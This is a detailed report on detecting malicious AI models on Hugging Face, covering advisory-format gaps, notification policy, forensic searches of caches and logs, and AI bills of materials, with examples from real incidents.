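In March 2026, GitHub announced that developers could turn on alerts from its tool Dependabot for malware in npm packages (*Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies*, 2026). Dependabot then checks a project against both existing and new advisories, so a developer who turns the alerts on today can learn about a malicious package that the project started using last year, even if npm has since removed it.

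Until recently, GitHub's Dependabot alerts on malicious packages covered only npm. *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (GitHub, July 2026) describes how GitHub added reports from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that started its collection in 2023 with more than 15,000 reports. The alerts now cover eight types of packages, including those on npm and PyPI (GitHub, *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*), but they don't cover AI models.

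Models are missing from OpenSSF's *malicious packages* partly because the collection accepts reports only about ecosystems that the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format supports. An ecosystem here is a family of packages, such as those on PyPI. The April list in pkg.go.dev's *osvconstants* (2026) contains 48 ecosystems, and neither Hugging Face nor any other model hub is one of them.

Nobody could therefore file a standard report about the fake OpenAI release listed under Hugging Face. A company can't look it up in the usual way either. OpenSSF's *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* shows how to check for compromised versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript library, by sending its name, version and ecosystem to a public database, but there is no ecosystem to enter for a Hugging Face model.

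### Adding models to the OSV format

OSV could add Hugging Face without a new kind of format. Chang and Cox (2026), in *Open Source Vulnerability format*, invite proposals for further ecosystems, and their list gained Azure Linux and TuxCare between the January and April versions. The format already includes extensions for the code editor VS Code, whose names combine a publisher and a product, much as Hugging Face's combine an owner and a model.

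An entry for the fake release could give the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter and mark every version as malicious. If an attacker took over a genuine model, its earlier versions would be safe, so the advisory would have to list each malicious commit hash. The format can also describe a range of Git commits, such as everything after a given commit, but a program needs a copy of the repository to work out which commits fall within the range, and Hugging Face may have removed the repository.

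The format has no standard field for file hashes, although it lets databases add their own fields and link to detection tools. An advisory containing only the repository's name would miss renamed copies. OpenSSF's collection accepts reports about packages that security researchers upload in the course of their work, so its rules would avoid long arguments about an uploader's intentions.

A new entry would not immediately produce alerts, because Dependabot reads the standard files where developers list their software packages. Developers usually put a model's name in program code or a settings file instead, so Dependabot or a similar tool would have to search those too. A model that someone downloaded through a browser may not appear in either.

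Some security companies have databases of malicious models. *Announcing Experimental Malware Scanning for the Hugging Face Ecosystem* (Jiang, 2025) describes one from Socket. Protect AI launched Insights DB, where users can read scan reports about individual models, and JFrog uses its own database to block downloads through its mirror software. These services can help their users, but each has its own records and rules. A company that checked a model in Insights DB before anyone knew about a threat would have to check again to learn about it.

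### Should Hugging Face have to notify downloaders?

The main argument for a duty to notify is that Hugging Face has information nobody else has. HiddenLayer could describe the fake OpenAI release in detail, but it could not tell who had downloaded it. Hugging Face could identify at least some of those people and email them with little effort. A victim who gets the email quickly may be able to replace a stolen password before the thief uses it.

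Hugging Face also helped users find the fake release by showing it on its trending list, which they could reasonably take as a sign of quality. The company did not intend this, but a site that recommends a file has more responsibility for what happens next than one that only stores it.

After a removal, Hugging Face knows that the file is malicious, but users who downloaded it can't take responsibility for the danger if they have no way of learning about it. An argument that Hugging Face's terms make users responsible for what they download would therefore be less convincing at this stage, though it is a fair rule for deciding who should check a file beforehand.

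Privacy is a more serious objection. To notify people, Hugging Face has to keep records of which models they downloaded, and those records can be sensitive. A company may not want anyone to know which models it is testing, and an individual may have downloaded a model for sexual or medical conversations. The intrusion of July 2026 showed that outsiders can break into Hugging Face's systems, so keeping more of these records would itself create a risk.

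A notice reveals a download only to the person who made it, provided it goes to the right address. The risk comes from storing the records, and Hugging Face could reduce it by deleting them after a fixed period. Three months would cover all the downloads of a model that researchers catch within days. It would miss the early downloads of something like nullifAI, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for not keeping everyone's history indefinitely. Hugging Face could also let users who want better protection choose a longer period.

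Emailing downloaders who were logged in would help them, even if they were only a tenth of the total. Email can't reach anonymous users, who may be the majority, so Hugging Face can also publish the file hashes and send warnings through its download library. Neither method requires Hugging Face to know who the user is.

JFrog examined models that Hugging Face had labeled "unsafe" and judged nearly all of them harmless, so emailing everyone who had downloaded a labeled model would mostly frighten people for no reason. GitHub's first malware alerts also caused false alarms, and GitHub paused them in 2022 because Dependabot was confusing companies' private packages with malicious public ones of the same name.

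GitHub's later solution only partly suits emails. GitHub now publishes imported malware advisories without waiting for a person to read them, because a malicious package can steal passwords within hours. To limit mistakes, it stops any import that exceeds a set number of advisories, and it can withdraw a whole batch at once. Hugging Face can't withdraw an email after the recipient has read it and wiped their computer, so a person should confirm that a file is malicious before Hugging Face contacts downloaders.

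The workload of issuing warnings would be manageable. Ali and Case found about one malicious model a day on Hugging Face in the spring and summer of 2026. Their system missed some, but a small team could review several times that number. The team could also skip files that only open a calculator, or send a milder warning about them.

Confusion over names is less likely on Hugging Face than on npm, because each model's name includes its owner. It can still happen if an attacker takes over an abandoned name, as Unit 42 warns. Someone who downloaded the genuine model before the takeover would have a file from a repository with the same name as the malicious one. A notice should give the commit hash and file hashes so that this person can see that their copy is safe.

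Attackers could also send fake notices telling people to install a "cleanup tool". Banks have the same problem with fraudulent emails and still need to contact their customers. Hugging Face could leave links and attachments out of its emails and show the full warning in the user's account after they log in.

A duty to warn would avoid most of these difficulties if it covered only confirmed malware and users whom Hugging Face can already identify. In the nullifAI case, Hugging Face could have given the file hashes to users who had downloaded the files while logged in on January 21, 2025, the day after the report, without revealing how the files had evaded Picklescan. Those users would have had 16 days to check their computers before the evasion method became public.

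## How an organization can search its own systems for a removed model

A company that learns a model has been removed can search its disks for copies and its logs for traces of the download. A copy shows that a computer has the file now. Copies can remain for years if nobody deletes them, but they may be in places nobody thinks to search. A log entry shows that a computer requested the file at a particular time, even if the file is now gone. However, companies often keep such logs for only weeks or months, and many logs omit the repository's name.

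Searching both logs and stored files can find cases that one search alone would miss. An employee who ran the fake OpenAI release and then deleted it might appear only in the logs. Someone who got the files from a colleague on a USB drive would have a copy but no record of a download.

### How the local cache is organized

By default, Hugging Face's library stores models in `.cache/huggingface/hub`, inside the user's home folder. Each repository gets its own folder, whose name consists of the word "models", the owner and the model, with two hyphens between the parts. EleutherAI/gpt-j-6b becomes `models--EleutherAI--gpt-j-6b`. The layout guide from Hugging Face describes three main folders inside it:

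- `blobs` holds the files themselves. The library names each one after a hash instead of using its original name.
- `snapshots` holds a folder for each downloaded commit, with the commit hash as its name. The files appear there under their original names, but each is a symbolic link, a pointer to the real file in `blobs`.
- `refs` holds short text files that record the latest commit the library has seen for each branch, such as main.

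In the guide's example, a user has downloaded two commits of a small language model. The model card changed between them but the weights did not, so the cache contains two model cards and one copy of the 321-megabyte weights file, which both snapshots link to. An investigator who finds a malicious file in `blobs` can follow the links to see which commits included it.

Some repositories also have a folder called `.no_exist`. When a program requests an optional file that the hub doesn't have, the library saves an empty file there to avoid repeating the request. Transformers makes such requests when it loads a tokenizer, the part of a model that splits text into tokens. An entry in `.no_exist` therefore suggests that someone tried to load the model, not just download it.

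The library never deletes cached files on its own. A sample listing in Hugging Face's cache guide includes a model last modified two years earlier. But users can delete files, and the command `hf cache prune` removes every commit that no branch or tag still points to. If an attacker replaced a malicious commit with a harmless one and a developer downloaded both, this command would delete the malicious copy and keep the harmless one.

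Lock files may remain as a trace of a download even after someone deletes the whole repository from the cache. The library creates a lock file while downloading a file so that two programs don't download it at once. The lock file is in a separate folder, `.locks`, and its path includes the repository's name and the downloaded file's hash. Hugging Face's list of what its deletion tool removes does not include lock files, so some may survive. A missing lock file does not show that the model was never downloaded, because other software may have removed it.

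The dates on cached files can help show when someone downloaded or last used a model, but Hugging Face's *Cache-system reference* warns that their reliability depends on the operating system. An antivirus scan can change the last-access date, as can opening a file to compute its hash, so it is best to record the dates first.

### The hashes in the file names

A file's name in `blobs` depends on whether the repository stores the file in Git itself or in Git LFS, an extension for large files. Files in LFS have their 64-character SHA-256 hash as a name, while files in Git have a 40-character name computed with the older SHA-1 algorithm. Large files are normally in LFS, but an owner can also assign whole types of file to it, so even a tiny weights file may have a SHA-256 name.

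For files it stores itself, Git computes the SHA-1 hash from a short header followed by the contents, according to the Git manual. The header consists of the word "blob", a space, the file's size in bytes and a zero byte. *Secrets Revealed*, a chapter of an online guide to Git, gives the example of a six-byte file containing the word "sweet" and a line break. Git puts "blob 6" and a zero byte in front of the contents, and the resulting hash is aa823728ea7d592acc69b36875a482cdf3fd5c8d. An ordinary SHA-1 program leaves out the header, so it produces a different hash for the same file.

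Security companies usually publish ordinary hashes. For example, Rapid7 lists a SHA-1 and a SHA-256 hash for ws.pth, a 495-byte malicious pickle file. If the repository stored the file with LFS, the SHA-256 hash will match the name of a cached copy. If the repository stored it directly in Git, neither hash will match the name, even though the SHA-1 hash is the same length.

ReversingLabs published only SHA-1 hashes for the nullifAI files, so the published hashes can't match any file name in the cache. A company has to compute the ordinary SHA-1 hash of each cached file's contents and compare it with the published hashes.

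Anyone who has the file can compute all of these hashes, but one hash can't be worked out from another. Researchers could therefore add the Git hash to their advisories with almost no effort, and companies could then find small files in most caches by name alone.

### A search for the fake OpenAI release

The quickest way for a company to check whether anyone on its staff has Open-OSS/privacy-filter is to search for a folder named `models--Open-OSS--privacy-filter`. The search is fast because it reads only folder names, and it finds copies that the Hugging Face library downloaded in the usual way. It should ignore capitalization, in case someone typed the repository's name differently.

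The company should also look for the six anthfu repositories, such as `models--anthfu--DeepSeek-V4-Pro`. Anyone who relied on the first version of HiddenLayer's warning on May 7 searched for only one repository and needs to search again.

Hugging Face's own tool can list cached models. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* explains that `hf cache ls` shows each repository with its size and dates, and that an extra option adds the commit hashes. The tool can also write the list in a format that other programs can read, which helps a company with hundreds of computers. However, it leaves out any repository whose folder is damaged and prints a warning instead. An antivirus program that deleted part of a malicious download could cause such damage, so searching directly for folder names is safer.

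Even if the company finds the folder, the harmful script may not be in it. Transformers fetches only the files it needs to load a model, which normally wouldn't include loader.py, but a program that downloaded the whole repository would have fetched the script too. The company therefore has to check the `snapshots` folder for loader.py and start.bat.

An organization needs file hashes to find renamed copies. HiddenLayer published a SHA-256 hash for loader.py that begins with 6db01158. The organization has to compute the SHA-256 hash of each file's contents and compare it with the published one, because searching for that hash among the file names in the cache's `blobs` folder would probably miss the script. Repositories usually store Python scripts in Git itself, so the cached script would have a 40-character SHA-1 hash as its name.

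Hashing every file on a disk full of models takes a long time, but a company searching for loader.py can hash only the small files. If the advisory gives the size of a weights file, the company can hash only files of that size.

The published indicators also need preparation before a search. One of HiddenLayer's six file hashes starts with a capital C, but most hashing programs print only lowercase letters, so the comparison has to ignore case. HiddenLayer puts brackets around the dots in the attackers' domain names so that nobody opens them by accident, and a log search will fail unless the brackets are removed.

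On many Windows computers, no cached file has a hash as its name. Windows normally lets a program create symbolic links only if the user has turned on Developer Mode or runs the program as an administrator. Without these links, the library doesn't use `blobs` and puts ordinary files in `snapshots` under their original names. The infostealer worked only on Windows, so a search that relied on hash names could fail on the computers at risk, but a search for loader.py by name would still work.

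The same can happen on other systems. Hugging Face's *Understand caching* describes a setting that turns off symbolic links, for use on shared disks that don't handle them well.

### Clones and other copies outside the cache

The fake release's page told visitors to clone (copy) the repository with Git. Git puts a clone in whatever folder the user is working in and names it after the model alone, so a clone of the fake release would be in a folder called privacy-filter, as would a clone of OpenAI's genuine release.

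A settings file in a clone's hidden .git folder records the address the clone came from. Searching these files for "Open-OSS" and "anthfu" will find clones even if someone has renamed their folders.

A script cloned on Windows may also have an unexpected SHA-256 hash, because Git for Windows often converts the line breaks in text files to the Windows format. The .git folder still contains the original text in compressed form, so an investigator can extract it with Git and compute its hash.

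Files downloaded through a browser have no .git folder. Windows often attaches the source address to them, but this information can disappear when someone copies them to another disk.

Users can also have Hugging Face's library download a model to a folder of their choice. The library then adds a `.cache/huggingface` folder beside the files. According to Hugging Face's source code, the records in it contain each file's commit hash, its SHA-256 or Git hash, and a timestamp. They don't include the repository's name, so a search for the name can miss the model. Users may also have deleted the records, since Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* says they can safely do so after the download.

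HiddenLayer published no commit hashes for the fake release. But a company that finds one confirmed copy can read its commit hash and search for that hash in every other folder of this kind.

Caches can also be outside users' home folders, where a search limited to those folders would miss them. Hugging Face's *Environment variables* lists several settings that move caches, including `HF_HOME` and `HF_HUB_CACHE`. Research clusters use such settings so that many people can share one copy of a model. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *How to use the global Hugging Face model cache* directs users of its cluster to `/data/huggingface/`.

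It is therefore better to search whole disks for folder names that begin with `models--`. An investigator can also search for CACHEDIR.TAG, the file that lets backup programs skip the cache under a convention proposed at bford.info, but this will find other programs' caches too.

Transformers keeps the custom scripts that some models need in a separate cache, `.cache/huggingface/modules`. A company that used facebook-llama/custom_code can look there for that model's scripts. The fake release's loader.py probably won't be there, because users ran it by hand. CERT/CC advises users to inspect or clear this folder from time to time because of the flaw that lets unapproved scripts into it. After an incident, an investigator should save a copy of the folder before anyone clears it.

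Some computers also have pieces of downloaded files, about 64 kilobytes each, in `.cache/huggingface/xet`. Searching for a repository's name or a published file hash won't find these pieces. Hugging Face turned this cache off by default in version 1.2.0 of the software that manages it.

### Network and mirror logs

When the library downloads a file, the address it requests contains the repository's name, the version and the file's name. For the harmful script in the fake release, the address would end in `/Open-OSS/privacy-filter/resolve/main/loader.py`. An organization that logs full addresses could see which computer requested the script and when.

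Most network equipment can't record the full addresses of downloads from Hugging Face, because the connection is encrypted. A firewall's log typically shows only that a computer contacted huggingface.co, as almost any computer used for AI work does. To record full addresses, a company needs a proxy that decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again.

Even a full address may not identify the commit. In the example above, "main" refers to the newest commit at the time of the request. If someone had downloaded a Mir2k model this way, the company would have to compare the time of the request with the date of the attacker's change. When the library downloads several files together, it replaces "main" with the commit hash, so the address does identify the commit.

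When someone clones a repository, the log shows the repository's name but not the names of its small files, because Git transfers them together. The repository's name is enough to identify exposure to the fake release, since anyone who cloned it received loader.py.

Large files usually come from servers other than huggingface.co. The log entries for these downloads show how much data a computer received but may not identify the model. If they don't, the investigator has to find the earlier request to huggingface.co.

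The fake release's scripts also made connections of their own, which show how far the attack got:

| Connection in the log | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The page /b/AVNNE on jsonkeeper.com | Someone ran loader.py, on any operating system |
| api.eth-fastscan.org or 89.124.93.110 | PowerShell carried out the attacker's command and started downloading malware |
| recargapopular.com | The infostealer was sending stolen data |

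Jsonkeeper.com is a public service with ordinary users, so a visit to the site is weak evidence of exposure unless the log includes the exact page. A decrypting proxy could have recorded the page, because loader.py did not check the server's identity and would have accepted a connection to the proxy instead.

An internal mirror often keeps better records than a firewall because it receives each request by repository and file name and can log which computer sent it. JFrog's command-line tool, for example, can direct the Hugging Face library to a mirror by setting the HF_ENDPOINT variable. The firewall then records only the mirror's connections to Hugging Face, so the mirror's log may be the only way to find the individual computers.

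This works only for people who use the mirror. HF_ENDPOINT affects Hugging Face's software but not Git. An employee who followed the fake page's instructions and cloned the repository from huggingface.co would have bypassed the mirror, unless the company blocked direct access to the hub.

The library does not normally log successful downloads, but its command-line tool prints the path of each downloaded file or folder, which includes the repository's name and usually the commit hash. Companies often save the printed output of automated tests, so searching those records for "models--Open-OSS" might reveal a download by a temporary computer that no longer exists. A developer's command history might also include the clone command.

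### What endpoint monitoring can show

Many companies install endpoint monitoring software, which records each program that starts on a computer, the command that started it and the network connections it makes. These records are often the best evidence of whether someone ran a malicious file.

In the fake release, the hidden PowerShell process opened a command window to run a file called update.bat. HiddenLayer notes that the attacker used an unusual option that keeps the window open after the file finishes. For a while, an organization could therefore spot the attack in a list of running programs, without monitoring software.

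Most other signs disappeared quickly. The file update.bat created a script, runner.ps1, that waited for up to a minute, started the infostealer and then deleted itself. The script also removed the exception that the attacker had added to Microsoft's antivirus program. A week later, an investigator would probably not find runner.ps1 even on an infected computer.

Monitoring records sent to a central server would still contain evidence of these steps. The infostealer tried to interfere with monitoring software only after Python had started PowerShell. SOC Prime's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), published six days after HiddenLayer's warning, includes queries for detecting the attack.

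Malicious pickles are harder to find in these records because the software may log that a developer started a training script but not which model the script opened. An investigator would instead look for what happened next, such as Python starting a command shell or connecting to 107.173.7.141, the address in the nullifAI models. This search would not find models with altered weights, which leave no such signs.

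These records are also incomplete in most organizations. A company may monitor its employees' laptops but not the servers that train models, and it may delete the records after a month or two.

### What Hugging Face reports to its customers

According to Hugging Face's *Download Analytics*, the page for an organization's administrators shows only each member's download total and last download date, plus a daily graph for the whole organization. It doesn't include repository or file names, so a company whose employees belong to the organization can't use the page to see which models they downloaded.

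The page counts only traffic through Hugging Face's content delivery network, so a small script that came directly from the hub might not appear. Hugging Face keeps the data for 90 days, so figures for May 7, 2026, when HiddenLayer found the fake release, would have disappeared in early August.

The date of a member's last download could help rule people out. If it is before April 24, when the anthfu repositories appeared, the member probably didn't download large files from any of the seven repositories while logged in. But most regular users will have a later date, and anyone can download a public model without logging in.

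Hugging Face also offers audit logs on its Team and Enterprise plans. Its *Audit Logs* lists all the events that administrators can see, such as creating a repository, changing its settings, adding a member or updating a payment method. The list does not include downloads of public models.

The audit log is more useful for learning what happened after an infection. If malware stole an employee's access token, the log might show that someone used it to create a repository or change its settings. Each entry includes the date, the location and an anonymized IP address. The log can also show that an employee uploaded a copy of the malicious model to the company's account.

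However, the list does not include ordinary commits to an existing repository, so an administrator would have to check the commit history of one of the company's models to find out whether a thief had changed it.

A company that suspects an infection can still ask Hugging Face to search its internal request records for the company's accounts and IP addresses, preferably before those records expire.

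### Which indicators still work

People rename files, upload them to other repositories, convert them and delete them. Each change defeats some indicators but not others:

| Indicator | Renamed folder or file | Uploaded to another repository | Converted to another format | Deleted from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository name | Can miss the copy, but still finds requests in logs | Misses it | Misses it, unless someone recorded the source | Works in proxy and mirror logs that include names |
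| Commit hash | Works if the snapshot's name or the download records remain | Usually misses it, because the new repository has its own commits | Misses it | Works in logs that include the hash |
| File hash | Works | Works if the file is unchanged | Misses it | Works only where a backup, mirror or log still has the file or its hash |
| Network address | Works if the code made a connection | Works if the code still uses that address | Can find the computer that ran the original, but not a harmless converted copy | Works while the logs last |

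The two versions of loader.py show why searching for one indicator isn't enough. A search for the hash of the version in Open-OSS/privacy-filter would miss the version in the anthfu repositories, but a search for the web address both versions share would find computers that had run either.

The nine nearly identical reverse-shell files that Casey and colleagues found are harder to search for because each has a different address and hash. Someone could not use one file's address or hash to find the other eight. A security tool that searches inside files for a distinctive piece of the shared code could find them all.

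Altered weights like PoisonGPT's make no network connections, so a company has to compare files to find them. The command `hf cache verify` checks files on disk against the hashes on the hub, and it works on ordinary folders as well as the cache. The company has to check a copy of PoisonGPT against the genuine EleutherAI/gpt-j-6b, because the copy would have matched PoisonGPT's own repository, where Mithril Security had uploaded the altered file.

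If the hashes match, the company can be confident that its files are the same as EleutherAI's. If they differ, the company still has to find out why, because its copy may come from an older commit of the genuine model, or someone may have saved it in a slightly different form.

### The order of the search

The order matters because logs expire and stolen passwords may already be in use. If the company has an inventory of its models, it can use that to decide which computers to check first. Otherwise, a reasonable procedure is:

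1. Save the proxy, mirror and endpoint records for the period when the repository was online. Pause any automatic job that deletes logs or cleans caches.
2. Collect the indicators from the latest version of each advisory, and put the hashes and addresses into a searchable form.
3. Search the logs for the malware's network addresses and the commands it started. Disconnect any computer that appears before continuing.
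4. Search the proxy, mirror and automated test logs for the repository's name. Block the model on the mirror so that nobody else receives it.
5. Search all disks for the repository's cache folder, and search the settings files of Git clones for its address.
6. Compute the hashes of files that could match, including those in shared folders, container images and backups.
7. If a copy turns up, save its commit hash and file hashes, then search again for those.
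8. Write down which computers, folders and dates the search did not cover. Repeat it if a researcher publishes new indicators.

The third step comes before the search for files because a computer that has contacted the attacker needs attention at once, while an unopened copy of the model can usually wait a few hours.

If the search finds nothing, the company knows that the files were not in the places it checked that day and that its remaining logs show no sign of them. The value of this result depends heavily on how long the repository was online. The fake release imitated a model that OpenAI published in late April 2026, and Hugging Face had removed the fake by early on May 8. A company with complete logs of full web addresses for those two weeks could be fairly sure that nobody had downloaded it through the company's network, but would know much less about laptops that employees used at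 home.

The anthfu repositories are harder to rule out, because HiddenLayer did not report when Hugging Face removed them. For the nullifAI models, a company would need records going back more than eight months before January 2025. If it had kept only 90 days of logs, it would have to rely on cached copies for the rest of that period, and some of the computers that held them might no longer exist.

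A search of disks alone can miss a serious infection. A company may run its tests each night in a new container and delete the container in the morning. If the tests loaded a malicious model, the model's code could have run every night for weeks without leaving a file behind. If the logs can't rule this out and the container had access to only a few passwords or keys, replacing them takes little work and is probably worth doing even without proof of infection.

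## What AI bills of materials and provenance records add

A company that keeps an inventory of its models can check it for a removed model before searching any disks. An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, is a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the programs and libraries in a product.

No organization is known to have used an AIBOM to find a malicious model, so the usefulness of AIBOMs has to be judged from what they contain and how well they would have applied to earlier incidents.

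### What an entry contains

The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX 3. CycloneDX lists a model as a component alongside the system's other software and lets the author attach a model card. SPDX 3 groups its fields into profiles, each for one purpose. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how a working group added profiles for AI models and datasets. The AI profile covers a model's identifiers, license, architecture, training and known risks.

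Suppose a software supplier trains PoisonGPT further on history textbooks and publishes the result as example-lab/history-chat. A school that uses this invented model could record it in either format:

| Information | Sample value | CycloneDX field | SPDX 3 field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository name | example-lab/history-chat | `group` and `name` | `name` |
| Commit hash | 3f9a1c… (40 characters) | `version` | `packageVersion` |
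| File hash | SHA-256, b27e04… (64 characters) | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` |
| Source address | huggingface.co/example-lab/history-chat | `externalReferences` | `downloadLocation` |
| Parent model | EleuterAI/gpt-j-6B | `pedigree.ancestors` | a `descendantOf` relationship |

CycloneDX requires only a type and a name for each component, so a bill of materials in that format can leave out most details about a model. SPDX 3 is stricter. nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists the supplier, download location, version, purpose and release time as required for a model, and SPDX's *AI* profile also requires a conclusion about the license. Neither format requires a file hash or the name of a parent model.

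The standards groups' examples omit useful fields too. The sample entry from the SPDX AI Working Group has no file hash, supplier or release time. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* includes a sample entry for a text-to-speech model. The entry lists the parent model and describes the model's accuracy and ethical risks at length, but has no file hash. A company that used either sample as a template could not recognize a renamed copy of a model from its records.

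*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 and found that neither has a dedicated field for noting whether loading a file can run code. A company that wanted a list of all its pickle files would have to add that information itself. CycloneDX makes this fairly easy, since Ecma TC54's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* lets users add any named property to an inventory. The company could use the same feature to record where it has installed each model, since an AIBOM normally shows which product contains a model but not which computers run that product.

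Government guidance recommends more than the formats require. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements for an AIBOM, which it calls an "SBOM for AI". For each model, the list includes an identifier, a hash of the model's files and the hash algorithm. It also includes the model's lineage, such as the model it was trained from, but puts this in a free-text description field, which a program can't search for a parent model as reliably as a dedicated field.

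### Package URLs for models

A package URL is a short text that identifies a piece of software in the same way in any tool. Ecma TC54's *Package-URL specification* defines seven parts, of which three are required. Package URL's *PURL TYPES* explains how to fill them in for a Hugging Face model:

| Part | Required? | For a Hugging Face model |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | Yes | Always `pkg` |
| Type | Yes | `huggingface` |
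| Namespace | No | The owner, with its exact capitalization |
| Name | Yes | The model's name, with its exact capitalization |
| Version | No | The commit hash, in lowercase |
| Qualifiers | No | Extra details, such as the address of a different server |
| Subpath | No | A file or folder inside the repository |

One of the examples in *PURL TYPES* is a small language model that has no owner in its name:

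`pkg:huggingface/distilbert-base-uncased@043235d6088ecd3dd5fb5ca3592b6913fd516027`

The package URL for the fake OpenAI release would be `pkg:huggingface/Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. Without a commit hash, a package URL covers every version of a repository. That is adequate for the fake release, which was malicious from the start. But if an attacker took over a genuine publisher's account for a week, a company whose records lacked commit hashes couldn't tell whether it had downloaded the model before or during that week.

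A package URL also doesn't normally show whether a program used a repository's pickle or its safetensors file, because there is no standard qualifier for the format. A company writing an AIBOM could name the file in the subpath, but few would think to do this unless they were preparing for this kind of incident.

### Would an AIBOM have found the copies?

An AIBOM leads a company to its copies of a removed model only if four things are true:

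1. The model entered the company through a process that recorded it.
2. The record contains an identifier that still works after someone renames the copy.
3. The inventory is current, and people can search it.
4. The warning identifies the model in the same way as the record.

A school that had built PoisonGPT into a chatbot could have met all four conditions. A developer who tried goober2 once on a laptop would probably have failed the first, so the other three would not have mattered.

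Even a fairly careful company can fail to meet one of the four conditions. If each condition held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 41%. The real figure would probably be higher, because a company that records all its models is also more likely to record their hashes.

### Recording a model that someone only tried

Companies usually write a bill of materials when they build or release a product. The goober2 model could open its reverse shell the first time a developer loaded it, before anyone decided whether to use it in a product. If the developer lost interest, no AIBOM would list the model.

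An AI bill of materials could also miss the fake OpenAI release. A user who followed the instructions on its page had the infostealer running within minutes. If an employee had deleted the folder that afternoon, the bill of materials for the company's next product release would not have listed it.

PoisonGPT is the case where an AIBOM helps most, because the most important copies are in working products, where a supplier should have listed them. The school could have asked the supplier for the chatbot's AIBOM and looked for the model's name, without knowing anything about caches or file formats.

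A company can also record models when employees download them, rather than waiting for a release. Its internal mirror could create an entry for every model requested. This would record a developer's download of goober2 to a laptop if it went through the mirror, but not a direct clone of the fake release.

An inventory made this way repeats much of what is in the mirror's log. But companies are likely to keep the inventory longer than the log, since an entry takes up only a few lines and has other uses, such as checking licenses.

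### Identifiers that survive renaming

A package URL contains the repository's name, so searching for one misses copies of the same model under other repository names. A company that downloaded PoisonGPT from Mithril's own account would have `pkg:huggingface/mithril-security/gpt-j-6B` in its AIBOM, and a search for EleuterAI would not find it. A search for the file's hash would find it if Mithril uploaded the same file to both repositories.

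A hash would have helped less with goober2, because the company could have used it to match an exact copy but not the related files, which contained different network addresses.

The fake OpenAI release shows that the company may also have hashed the wrong file. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group gives the weights as its main example of what to hash, but the harmful code was in loader.py. An AIBOM with only the hash of the weights would not have matched any hash in HiddenLayer's warning. If the attacker had included OpenAI's genuine weights, the hash would have matched the real model's, and the entry would have looked reassuring.

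Companies can avoid this by recording the hash of every file in a repository when they download it. This takes little extra work, since most repositories contain few files. The G7 guidance also advises authors to include every software identifier they have for a model. A record with the package URL, the commit hash and all the file hashes would match a warning that listed any one of them.

### Keeping old versions of the inventory

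An accurate AIBOM can still miss a past infection. Suppose a company used goober2 in a test system and replaced it a week later. Its current AIBOM would correctly leave the model out, but someone could have taken passwords from the test system during that week. The company also needs the earlier version of the AIBOM.

Dated versions of the inventory would also show the school with PoisonGPT when its chatbot started using the altered model, so teachers would know which saved conversations to check. The G7 list includes a version and a timestamp for the inventory itself, which make this possible if the author keeps the old files.

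How often a company updates its inventory matters most for short attacks, such as the fake OpenAI release. If a company updated its inventory on the first of each month, an employee could have downloaded, run and deleted the files between two updates.

A match in an outdated inventory is still good evidence that the company used the model, but a missing entry doesn't prove that the company didn't use it.

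A company also has to be able to search all its inventories at once. If it has 200 products, it may have 200 AIBOMs in different teams' folders, some from suppliers and in a different format. Unless someone has collected them in a database, checking them could take longer than searching the disks.

Making the inventory only after a warning doesn't work either. A common tool from OWASP, a nonprofit that promotes software security, creates an AIBOM by reading the model's public page on Hugging Face, and the page for goober2 was gone by the time JFrog described the model.

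### Matching the warning to the record

HiddenLayer's warning gave the web addresses of all seven repositories, but no package URLs, commit hashes or hashes of model weights. The addresses are easy to convert to package URLs by hand, because only the part before the owner and model name changes. JFrog's post on goober2 and Mithril's on PoisonGPT also gave repository names, so the same method would work for them.

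The difference in identifiers is therefore a minor obstacle for a person who has read the warning. But someone has to read it, realize that it applies to AI models in use at the company, and carry out the search, because the alerts that automate this for software packages don't cover models. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group acknowledges that an inventory is not enough by itself and should be connected to security advisories and scanning tools.

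Automatic matching would also have to allow for human error. Package URLs for Hugging Face models are case-sensitive, so if an employee typed "open-oss/privacy-filter" in lowercase, a strict comparison would treat it as a different model from the one with the correctly capitalized name. Ignoring capitalization might occasionally produce a false match, but a person could quickly rule it out.

Some reports, such as the one about the 23andMe model, don't contain anything that a company could match against its AIBOM. A company that had listed that model wouldn't know it was the one in the news.

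### How complete the records are

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) tested how much information a program could collect about models on Hugging Face. They started with 2,942,466 public models, kept those with more than 100 downloads, and used OWASP's tool to generate AI bills of materials for the remaining 97,940.

The tool gives each AIBOM a score out of 100. The model card counts for 30 points, links to outside sources for 10, and three categories of basic information for 20 each. The mean score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. The category averages add up to about 57 points, and the tool's penalties for missing fields account for the difference between that total and the mean score.

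| Field | Share of AIBOMs that had it |
|---|---|
| Package URL | 100% |
| Version | 100% |
| Download location | 99.99% |
| License | 73.14% |
| Training or other datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |

The AIBOMs are more useful for tracing than their low average score indicates, because many of the missing points were for information such as intended use and ethical considerations, which would not help anyone find a malicious file. Every AIBOM had a package URL, which is enough to find a model under its original name.

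An AIBOM could score well and still be useless for tracing a renamed copy or a derived model, because the fields that Erfan and colleagues report do not include file hashes or parent models.

A filled-in field may also contain nothing useful. Almost every AIBOM had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 had one with more than placeholder text. The tool takes its information from the repository, so an impersonator can influence what the AIBOM says. For example, an AIBOM generated from the fake OpenAI release's page could have repeated OpenAI's description of the genuine model.

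The study covers popular models better than suspicious ones. PoisonGPT, for example, had too few downloads to qualify when Vice reported on it. Erfan and colleagues also mention an earlier test of another generator, ALOHA, on 312 models. That test had similar problems with incomplete information and nonstandard model cards.

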